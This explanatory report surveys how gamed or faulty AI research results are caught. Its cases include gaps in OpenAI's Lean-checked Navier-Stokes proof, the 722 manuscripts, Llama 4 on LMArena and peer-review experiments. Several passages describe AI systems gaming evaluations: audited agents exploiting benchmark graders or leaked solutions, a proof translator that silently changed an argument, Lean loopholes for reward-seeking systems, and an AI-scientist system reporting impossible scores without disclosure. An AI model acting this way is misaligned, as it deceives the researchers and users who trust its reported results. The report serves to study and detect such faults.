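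The first step does not apply to OpenAI's flow, because the flow's force uses functions that are exactly zero outside some region and non-zero inside it. Such a function can be smooth but cannot be analytic, because an analytic function that is zero in one region is zero everywhere.

The theorem excludes an unforced blow-up with these two features, but not one with a core that is only nearly symmetric. Constantin and colleagues say they don't know how to relax the exact symmetry in general. Their result is therefore a little narrower than Howlett's conclusion that the blow-up disappears without the force and that OpenAI's method can never solve the full problem, barring some completely new idea. They also took the properties of the flow from OpenAI's manuscript and did not verify its proof.

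The word "loophole" is contested because others were working on the forced version before OpenAI was. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing forces that make fluids blow up, and Córdoba told Howlett, "All fluids we know of are under some kind of external force." The day before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted forced blow-ups for related equations. They accuse OpenAI of using their unpublished ideas, which the company denies. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that the European Mathematical Society called OpenAI's announcement a milestone and noted that its strategy was close to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng.

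The forced version still attracted few researchers. Martínez-Zoroa says that most other groups were considering the case without a force, and Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* quotes Buckmaster as writing that "almost nobody" was working on his approach.

If the proof is correct, the result is not gamed. The claimed ability was to prove a very hard theorem, and proving C takes that ability. Fefferman's statement had openly allowed a force for 26 years, and human experts were trying to use it. A better criticism is that the opening paragraph of OpenAI's announcement says the equations can develop a singularity but does not mention the external force, so a reader could easily think the company had also refuted option A. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

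### What Lean certifies

In Lean, every step of a proof has to follow from axioms, definitions and earlier results. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails, whether a person or a language model wrote it. Scientific American says this check "all but guarantees" that OpenAI's proof is correct.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post on a company blog, describes what the kernel leaves to people. A file can add axioms of its own, and so assume something it should prove. It can contain the keyword `sorry`, which tells Lean to accept a gap for the time being. Some commands also hand part of the checking to a compiler, which is a larger program and harder to trust. These are the obvious exploits for an AI system that earns a reward whenever Lean accepts its proof. But they are easy to detect, because the command `#print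 axioms` lists what a theorem rests on.

The remaining weakness is that the formal statement may not match its title. Suppose somebody formalised option C but forgot to require the force to be smooth at the moment of blow-up. The equivalent of the worthless first example, in which the force becomes infinite along with the speed, would then count as a solution, and Lean would accept a short, correct proof of it.

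A reader must know both the Clay problem and Lean to notice this, but needs to read only the final theorem and the definitions it depends on, not the roughly 100 pages of argument.

Mathematicians have been slow to accept the result despite the 17-hour computer check. As of 12 September, Duraiswami had found no refereed independent verification. Later that month, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* called the proof neither confirmed nor refuted, since the first papers about it had assumed it was correct. The Clay Institute called the problem "apparently" solved and said the proof still needed checking, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. In November, *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) still cited the proof as a preprint.

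Duraiswami also tried to compute part of the flow with the help of an AI model. The central vortex he obtained met one set of OpenAI's conditions to within 0.2%, but another condition failed for every smooth version he tried. He did not attempt the oscillations in the surrounding ring, which occur at distances no computation can reach. His work therefore neither confirms nor refutes the proof, and a formal check can go further here than a numerical one.

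### A formal proof that differs from the written one

In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (October 2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued that OpenAI's Lean proof does not show that the company's written proof is correct. An AI system had translated the written argument into Lean, and the only test of success was whether Lean accepted the result. The system could therefore pass the test even if it changed the argument.

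In a school-level example, researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that the polynomial $p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative for $x \ge -1$. The proof relied on the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because it equals −1 at $x=0$, while $p(0)=1$. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Lean accepted it, but this is not evidence that the submitted proof was correct.

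They found similar differences in OpenAI's files. One concerns Lemma 8.6, which bounds the solution of an equation in terms of its input $F$, a smooth function on a square whose opposite edges are joined. The written lemma bounds $m$ derivatives of the solution using $m+4$ derivatives of $F$. The Lean version uses $m+5$, so it proves a weaker result.

The written count can be checked by hand. $F$ is a sum of waves with different frequencies $k$. If $m+4$ of its derivatives are bounded, the waves shrink at least as fast as $|k|^{-(m+4)}$. Solving the equation can enlarge each wave by a factor of about $|k|$, and taking $m$ derivatives enlarges it by up to $|k|^m$. This leaves

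$$|k|^{m}\cdot|k|\cdot|k|^{-(m+4)}=|k|^{-3}$$

The number of waves with a frequency near $R$ grows in proportion to $R$, so their total behaves like the sum of $R\cdot R^{-3}=1/R^2$, which is finite. Four extra derivatives are therefore enough, but the Lean proof uses a cruder estimate that requires a fifth. The written lemma seems to be right here, and the weaker version is evidently enough for the theorem, since Lean accepts the rest of the formal proof.

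The second difference is more fundamental. Equation 10.19 in the paper bounds a quantity involving the pressure, but the Lean file proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare and that neither simply replaces the other.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the paper's intermediate steps need the same peer review as anyone else's. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They also prove that faithfully translating ambiguous mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, and specialists can still compare the written and Lean versions of a particular paper lemma by lemma, as Bastounis and colleagues did with some help from GPT-6 Astra.

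OpenAI describes the files as formalisations of the "results" in its paper, which does not clearly mean that they follow the paper's argument at every step. This hardly matters for the prize question, where only the theorem counts, but it matters more to mathematicians who want to build on the method. Constantin and colleagues, for example, rely on particular statements in the written paper about the flow. If one of these were wrong, the theorem could still be true, but their conclusion about OpenAI's construction might not follow.

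### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts on GitHub, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claims included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science.

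An advisory group of mathematicians says its participation does not validate OpenAI's results, Mediafax reports. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* nevertheless gives the impression that the group had confirmed the breakthroughs.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 more to repair proofs, correct claims, clarify assumptions and update a citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

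A sign error is an ordinary mistake that human mathematicians also make, and nothing suggests that the model was exploiting a weakness in its grading. A Lean proof that followed the argument faithfully would have failed at the faulty step, although a translator of the kind Bastounis and colleagues describe might have silently repaired the step or proved a weaker result.

Press accounts disagree about who found the error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which relies on Scientific American, says that experts found it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit. Mint says both that researchers identified errors and that OpenAI identified the sign error.

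None of these accounts names an outside expert who reported the error. OpenAI's version is more specific, but the company is its only source. Both versions could be true if an expert noticed the error while OpenAI was checking its own files. The withdrawal is therefore not a clear example of outsiders catching a fault, since OpenAI could equally have published first and finished its own checks a day later.

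About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. A company representative cited by Fakti.bg said about half were released without full verification. The two figures may measure different things, but either way, a large part of the collection depends on human readers to check it. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. He was not surprised that one error had spread to several papers.

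Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent Lean user, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal proof. That could mean one of the 30, which would make Lean proofs much rarer in number theory than in the collection as a whole, or one of the seven, which is too small a sample to compare. He expects acceptance to take time.

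Other readers mostly complained about the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote in The Conversation that a senior colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. The colleague would have rejected it immediately if he had been refereeing it for a journal, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*.

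Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, about one of the headline results, and its answer described the result as a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence, because an expert would need to check that answer too. An unreadable proof may be correct, but readers have little way to check it without a Lean version.

Techno-Science points out that a Lean proof also cannot show that a result is new or worth having. The Erdős problems had shown how easily people can misjudge whether a result is new. It is also unclear who chose the problems in the 722 manuscripts. Some were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians told Scientific American they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. They suspected that the model had posed these problems itself. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine on this point. If the mathematicians are right,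 the number of "open problems" solved is a poor measure of ability, because a model can choose questions nobody has tried to answer.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, asked OpenAI to also publish the problems its model had failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Dividing the 372 families by 4,000 does not give a success rate, because one problem may produce several results and OpenAI selected what it published. The company did not release the prompts either. Sutherland therefore regards the claim that a single agent solved these problems in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model.

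According to Infobae, the share of main results with a Lean proof was still about 42% by the end of November. Besides the three withdrawn papers, OpenAI had corrected others whose faults had invalidated their conclusions. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the original 722, but that percentage is a poor estimate of how many contain errors, because it covers only faults found by 7 October. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

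## What knowledge each detection took, and which cases go unseen

Checking OpenAI's mathematics required different knowledge from checking Sakana's kernels, and outsiders had very different material to work with. Times in the table run from publication of the claim or benchmark to the first public critique. The last row covers Meta's Llama 4, discussed later in this section.

| Case | Who found the fault | Decisive clue | Knowledge needed | Material released | Time | Authors' response |
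|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana's GPU kernels | Users on X | Speed-ups beyond what the chip allows | GPU memory and timing | Kernels and PyTorch versions | Hours | Apology, amended paper |
| SWE-bench | A researcher at Meta | An agent citing a later fix | Git | Test environments, trajectories | About 20 months | Repaired environments |
| GPT-4 and MIT exams | Three MIT students | Unanswerable questions marked as solved | The courses, Python | Code, test questions | Two days | Withdrawal, for another stated reason |
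| gzip | A programmer | Ties always counted as correct | Nearest-neighbour methods | Code | At most five weeks after the conference | Denied a bug, added corrected results |
| Brain recordings to text | Other researchers in the field | Noise scored as well as brain data | How language models write | Code, or a disclosure in the paper | Over two years | Not documented |
| Reasoning baselines | Three researchers | Higher scores for the same models elsewhere | Usual scores of those models | Untrained models, test settings | Under six months | One team tested more prompts, later added a warning |
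| A-Lab | Chemists | Missing diffraction peaks | Crystallography, older literature | Graphs in a supplement | 40 days | Correction after two years |
| Google's chip layouts | A university laboratory | An old method did better | Chip design | Part of the code, no TPU designs | Over a year | Still disputed |
| Erdős problems | The keeper of the list | "Open" taken to mean unsolved | The list and its literature | Posts on X | Hours | Post deleted |
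| Llama 4 | Users and bloggers | A phrase in the announcement | Almost none | Announcement, a different version of the model | Two days | Denied training on test data |

### Four kinds of knowledge

Some of these faults are invisible to anyone who doesn't know how the underlying software works. PyTorch reuses memory without erasing it, and Git keeps commits that a plain `git log` doesn't list. Most people who work on such tools know this, but someone can build a benchmark, or read a paper about one, without needing to. Someone with this knowledge can also find a fault before anyone has caught a system exploiting it, as Epoch AI's engineer did when looking at SWE-bench's project histories.

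Experts usually start looking because a reported value seems implausible, which they can judge without the code. Tri Dao knew roughly how fast the chip could go, and one of the critics of the reasoning papers had helped to measure a much higher score for the same untrained model. But an odd value is little help in finding the cause. Readers who distrusted IQuest-Coder's score were right that it was too high but guessed the wrong cause. When a fault produces an ordinary-looking number, such as the low baseline for Qwen, only the few readers who know the usual value notice it.

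Whether a result is new depends on what the field already knows, and much of that knowledge isn't collected in any single database. Chemists could correct the A-Lab's claims because they knew papers from the 1980s, and Bloom could correct OpenAI's because he maintains the list of Erdős problems.

Finally, a reader may need to know what a task was meant to ask. The MIT students recognised questions that nobody could answer, and specialists in fluid dynamics knew that most of their colleagues wanted an answer without an external force. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. The program was correct and the data were real, but such a model is meant to identify patients before a doctor has diagnosed them, when nobody has prescribed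 the drugs yet. Kapoor and Narayanan offer no general rule for spotting this kind of leakage because it depends so much on the problem.

Without any of this knowledge, a reader can judge a result only by its score, which an exploit raises just as ability would. A 147-fold speed-up impresses a general reader more than a 1.5-fold one, but a GPU specialist would believe only the smaller figure. The usual signs of careful work don't rule out an exploit either. Sakana had timed its kernels more than once, the SWE-bench agents had passed tests written by the projects' own developers, and anyone who reran the gzip code would have got the published numbers.

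### Llama 4 on LMArena

Expertise mattered much less in the case of Llama 4, where the question was which model had earned the score. LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, is a public leaderboard based on votes. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical model turns these battles into scores, with

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

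so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes.

Meta released two Llama 4 models for download on 5 April 2025. The larger one, Maverick, took second place on LMArena, but Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), attributes the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", which Meta had not released. The phrase was easy to overlook. Even Willison, a programmer who writes regularly about language models, reported the second place in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* and later added a correction saying that he had missed the phrase.

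Users noticed that the version of Maverick on LMArena behaved very differently from the one they could run themselves. Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), published two days after the release, connected this difference to the phrase in the announcement and called the results fake. The next day LMArena released more than 2,000 battles. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the version it tested was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

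The battles showed long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth. The version people could download was in 32nd place by 12 April. (The drop in rank looks more dramatic than the drop in quality may have been, because many models on the list have nearly the same score.)

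Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed the uneven quality on services that were still setting the models up. Some of the poor results outside LMArena had innocent causes. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had been rejecting answers phrased as "The best answer is A". When it accepted them, its score for Scout, the smaller model, rose from 36 to 43. But neither explanation accounts for the LMArena result, because Meta had entered a different model there. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

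Anyone could have caught this by reading one sentence carefully. But outsiders could not measure its effect, because they did not have the experimental version and only LMArena could test the released one with its voters.

### The privately tested variants

People had also suspected that Meta was testing several models on LMArena and keeping the best. A passage in the newsletter thezvi put the number at seven or more. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included LMArena's separate leaderboard for images. The abstract of the paper's NeurIPS version also gives the figure of 27, but attributes it to "one provider".

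Testing many variants and publishing one raises the expected score even if all of them are equally good, because each score contains some luck. If the scores of $N$ variants follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{expected best score}=\mu+c_N\,\sigma,\qquad c_{2}\approx 0.56,\quad c_{10}\approx 1.54,\quad c_{20}\approx 1.87,\quad c_{50}\approx 2.25$$

The size of the gain therefore depends on the standard deviation, $\sigma$. Singh and colleagues' paper gives two incompatible results for its simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. These would require a $\sigma$ of about 65 and 27, respectively. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the critics chose $\sigma$ arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000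 votes, which implies a $\sigma$ of only 5. An 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of the votes. LMArena adds that even this small gain disappears as new votes come in after release.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. LMArena's estimate concerns luck in the voting. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of luck by entering the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly replies that the margins of error overlap, and a gap of 17 points is well within chance. But a developer who picks the better of two scores exploits that chance variation, at least until enough new votes arrive.

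Real differences between variants do not fade in this way. Two versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, and that gap is probably not all luck. LMArena thinks it is good for developers to use its votes to find their best model. That is reasonable when the developer releases that model and claims only that people like its answers. But Meta had not released the version it advertised, and the adjustment for style suggests that part of that version's appeal was presentation.

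They also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say that an unstated policy let a few preferred companies test privately, and they found no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena answers that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that it had helped Cohere with nine unreleased models since January 2025. Cohere employs many of the critics, including the lead authors, and competes on the leaderboard. The critics disclose this and say they began investigating after one of their models seemed to appear in too few battles.

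LMArena and its critics disagree less than it seems about the share of battles that went to open models. A developer's share of battles also determines how much user data it can collect. LMArena disputes a figure of 8.8% for open models and gives 40.9% instead. The critics' paper gives 8.9%, but that covers only fully open-source models. It lists another 29.7% for models whose weights anyone can download, and the total of 38.6% is close to LMArena's number. Google and OpenAI alone received about 19% and 20%.

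LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. It did not plan to ban withdrawing scores, which was the critics' first recommendation. The critics never saw the scores of Meta's 27 private variants, so only LMArena and Meta can know how much testing that many raised Meta's score.

### Why a list of caught cases misleads

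The table includes only cases that somebody caught. Most involve a famous claim or a widely used benchmark, but that is weak evidence of where gamed results are most common. Suppose that one in ten papers reports a gamed result, both among 100 famous papers with public code and among 900 obscure papers without it. That makes 10 famous cases and 90 obscure ones. If specialists check half of the famous papers but only one in a hundred of the obscure ones, they will catch about five famous cases and one obscure case, and miss the other 94. Famous papers with public code might then look the least trustworthy, although in this example they are no worse than the rest.

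The detection times have a similar bias. The table can include only faults that have been found, so a fault that has gone unnoticed since 2022 does not appear, and typical delays are probably longer than those listed.

Secrecy also distorts the list, because a company that releases nothing is less likely to appear on it. Outsiders could quickly disprove Sakana's claim because they had the kernels, while the argument about Google's chip layouts continues because outsiders don't have the designs.

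### Data leakage across the sciences

A better picture requires checking whole groups of results, including those nobody suspected. Reviewers in many sciences have done this for papers that use machine learning. Kapoor and Narayanan collected their findings in 2023 and counted 294 papers affected by data leakage in 17 fields. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, from 41 reviews.

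For 20 of these reviews the list gives both the number of papers examined and the number with errors. Together they examined 1,014 papers and found errors in 560, or 55%. The share varies enormously:

| Field and year of the review | Papers examined | Papers with errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite imaging, 2019 | 17 | 17 | 100% |
| Law, 2023 | 171 | 156 | 91% |
| Radiology, 2022 | 50 | 39 | 78% |
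| Neuropsychiatry, 2020 | 100 | 53 | 53% |
| Radiology, 2021 | 62 | 16 | 26% |
| Neuroimaging, 2021 | 122 | 18 | 15% |

The 55% can't be taken as an estimate for science as a whole, because the list includes only reviews that found problems, and researchers are more likely to review a field they already suspect. Both facts bias the share upward, but most of the reviewers read only the papers and not the code, so they missed errors that the text does not reveal, which biases it downward. Nobody knows which effect is larger. A paper with an error may also still have a correct conclusion, since the result may hold in a narrower setting or shrink only slightly once corrected.

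Kapoor and Narayanan's own study of civil-war prediction found errors in four papers from leading political-science journals. The papers had claimed that complex models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. One had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two had reused a faulty dataset, and one had given the model variables that stood in for the answer. With these errors corrected, the complex models did not perform substantively better. According to Princeton University, nobody could have caught any of the errors by reading the papers.

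### Audits of agent benchmarks in 2026

AI agents leave trajectories, so an auditor can read every run instead of only the suspicious ones. A leaderboard's list of known offenders is much less complete, and nobody can tell from it how many entries were clean. Terminal-Bench's list includes three companies, one of which had also changed the time limits in an earlier submission.

In the audit for *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, language models read every trial in the audited leaderboard runs, and people checked each exploit the models reported against the commands and the grading code. The benchmark's developers count an attempt only if the commands reveal its purpose, because some tested models explain their reasoning much more openly than others. They published a list of every deliberate attempt they found and a separate list of eleven borderline cases.

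The largest of these audits covers 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, work at Scale AI. They treated a pass as legitimate unless there was evidence against it, and called it a violation only if the trajectory showed a specific exploit, a deliberate choice to use it and an effect, at least an intended one, on the grade. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, these are the shares of passed tasks with at least one violation:

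| Model | Tasks passed | Tasks with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% |

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at least once in most of their passes in this comparison, and an ordinary leaderboard would have counted those passes in full. The later models did much better. Part of Fable 5.1's improvement comes from counting only passes, since a task drops out if the model stops cheating and fails it. But Fable 5 still had violations on 24 (67%) of the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed.

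These rates do not apply to other benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 13%. Luo and colleagues also cite METR's finding that o3 hacked 30.4% of its runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, perhaps because it could see the scoring code in the first set. NIST reports that CAISI reviewed its own logs and found successful solutions obtained by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, it found at least 0.1% of runs succeeded by using leaked solutions and 0.2% by tricking the grader. The methods also differ, since Luo and colleagues count a task if any of several attempts involved a violation, while CAISI counts individual logs.

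The audits can also miss cases. Two of Scale AI's researchers independently labelled 39 runs and disagreed in five of them about whether the pass was legitimate, so even people with the full trajectory are sometimes unsure. Auditors also can't tell from a trajectory whether a model has memorised a fix. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0% therefore means only that the auditors found no deliberate exploits in those 96 tasks.

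Faults in a benchmark can also have little effect on how models rank. In *Benchmarks as Software*, the ranking of the 19 agents barely changed after the repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0.

The leakage reviews and the audits show that gamed or faulty results can make up more than half of a group that nobody had previously checked as a whole, but not how many remain undetected across AI research. To estimate that number, specialists would have to sample published results at random, including obscure ones, and get enough material from the authors to check each one.

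## Why reviewers before publication miss these faults

Some gamed results, such as Sakana's kernels, the MIT preprint and OpenAI's Erdős claims, were public before any reviewer had seen them. But reviewers had approved the gzip paper, both papers on brain recordings and the A-Lab article. It is hard to measure how often reviewers miss faults in real papers, because nobody has a complete list of the faults. Researchers at medical journals avoided this problem by planting errors in papers themselves.

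### Planted errors in medical papers

Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who reviews the reviewers?*, sent a fictitious manuscript full of errors to the reviewers of an emergency-medicine journal. Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997) include a similar experiment by Godlee, Gale and Martyn, who took a paper that a medical journal had accepted and weakened it with the authors' permission. In 2008 Schroter and colleagues weakened three reports of clinical trials. *Keep calm and carry on* and *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* both summarise that experiment.

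| Experiment | Reviewers | Serious errors planted | Errors a reviewer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 262 received the manuscript | 10 | About a third |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 of 420 replied | 8 | 2 (median) |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 | 2.6 to 3.0 (mean) |

A typical reviewer therefore found between a quarter and a third of the errors. These counts may slightly understate what reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found two fatal errors can recommend rejection without listing the rest. In Baxt's experiment, the number of errors reviewers reported did vary with their recommendation. But 68% of those reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions, which is hard to explain as saving effort.

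Several reviewers together should do better. If each of three reviewers has an independent chance of one in three of noticing an error, the chance that at least one of them notices it is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 \approx 70\%$$

This is too optimistic when some errors are much harder to see than others. Suppose a reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing each error in the easier half and a 6% chance of noticing each one in the harder half, which still averages 33%. Three reviewers would then catch 94% of the easy errors but only 17% of the hard ones.

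The medical detection rates do not apply directly to machine learning. Conference papers usually get at least three reviews, and authors can answer questions, whereas the medical reviewers worked alone. But the planted errors were all in the manuscript, so a reviewer could find them by reading. A reviewer can't find an old result in a chip's memory or a fix in a project's history that way. Such faults are probably closer to the 6% kind.

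More training doesn't seem to help much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines four trials with 616 reviewers and finds no improvement from workshops, mentoring or feedback, though the trials varied too much to rule out a small one. In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) compared editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews with the reviewers' backgrounds. Neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics predicted a good review. However, an experiment in the 1997 abstracts found that people trained in statistics or epidemiology wrote slightly better reviews. Both studies relied on quality ratings, which may miss the specific knowledge needed to spot a particular fault in a paper.

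Review forms may also draw reviewers' attention away from such faults. Lebeau, Steinmann and Michael, also in the 1997 abstracts, surveyed the editors of 119 clinical journals. Nearly all who replied rated sound methods highly when deciding whether to accept a paper. Yet only 33% of their review forms covered important aspects of study design, and only 7% covered how the researchers had assessed their measurements. An evaluation harness is a measuring instrument, so most of the exploits in AI research are faults in measurement.

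### The same paper before two committees

NeurIPS has tested its review process in a different way. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers gave about 10% of the submissions to two separate committees and compared their decisions. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, describe the first experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the second and compare it with the first:

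| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the conference | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed about acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

If two committees each accepted 22.7% of papers at random, they would disagree on about 35.1% of all papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The real committees disagreed less often than that, but about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the organisers had repeated the process.

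Most of this disagreement was apparently about how good a paper was rather than whether it was correct. The organisers accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless somebody had found a fatal flaw. The committees disagreed on 203 papers in 2021, and the organisers rejected four of these for such a flaw, including one that a committee had chosen for a spotlight presentation. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. A second review therefore rarely found a fatal flaw in a paper the first had accepted. Perhaps fatal flaws were rare, or perhaps both committees missed most of them, which the experiment could not have detected.

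When reviewers had to notice a problem without prompting, they were much less consistent. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for ethical concerns and the other set flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

Honours such as talks and spotlights are also a poor guide. One set of committees chose 29 papers for them and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions.

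Reviewers have little time for each paper. In 2021, more than 8,000 unpaid reviewers wrote about three reviews each, and almost every NeurIPS submission received at least three. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that rapid growth has made reviewing worse, because conferences match papers to reviewers automatically and many reviewers get papers on subjects they don't know well. That is plausible, but committees reviewing the same papers disagreed about as often in 2021 as in 2014, when the conference was less than a fifth of the size.

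Rerunning an experiment can take longer than the whole review. In one of the medical trials, reviewers spent just under two hours on a manuscript, while each of Shao's training runs took about a day.

### A workshop paper with overlapping data

In 2025 reviewers accepted a paper with a serious fault in its data, which the team that submitted it later described. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) presents a system from Sakana AI, the company behind the AI CUDA Engineer, that proposes a research idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. With the organisers' agreement, the team submitted three manuscripts written by the system to an ICLR conference workshop. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. They gave one manuscript scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed in advance.

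The paper tested a way of helping neural networks deal with new combinations of familiar parts. The method penalised a network during training if its internal representation changed too abruptly from one symbol to the next. It did not work on the test problems, which were arithmetic expressions. The reviewers liked the analysis of the failure. They asked for a better explanation of why the penalty should help, a second type of network and more varied tasks.

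Sakana's team then found in the code that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. This is data leakage, and it makes the reported accuracies unreliable. The team also found faults in the text. One graph contradicted the paper's claims, and the caption for another gave a wrong interpretation. The description of the penalty could mislead readers into thinking it applied to the network's hidden states, when the code applied it to the input, and one of the two published reviews makes this mistake.

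The case is limited evidence about peer review. The paper claimed no success, so the leakage did not inflate a reported improvement. Workshops also have lower standards than main conferences, and the team thought the paper was a borderline acceptance even with its faults. One acceptance out of three submissions also does not measure how well the system does research, because the team had picked three ideas from about forty, run each several times and submitted the best manuscript from each.

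### Detection with and without the code

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested The AI Scientist-v2 and a similar system, Agent Laboratory, for four kinds of fault. They invented a task so that neither system could know the answers from its training data. In this task, a program had to work out a hidden rule for sequences of coloured shapes, such as "exactly three triangles and an even number of squares".

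In the first test, each system had to choose four benchmarks from 20 datasets of varying difficulty. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of its runs. The AI Scientist-v2 picked from the easiest fifth 18% of the time, and 47% of the time when it had access to the best previous score on each dataset.

To test for leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the answers at random. Even a perfect method could then score only about 80% or 70% unless it had looked at the test answers. Neither system did, but in four of 20 runs The AI Scientist-v2 reported far higher scores, including three of 100%, because it had used only part of the data or had generated its own. Some of the resulting papers did not mention this. A reviewer with only the paper would not have known about the flipped answers, and so would not have recognised 100% as impossible.

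The third test offered two equally valid measures of success and made the results look worse on one of them. Neither system systematically chose the more flattering measure. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which measure its instructions listed first.

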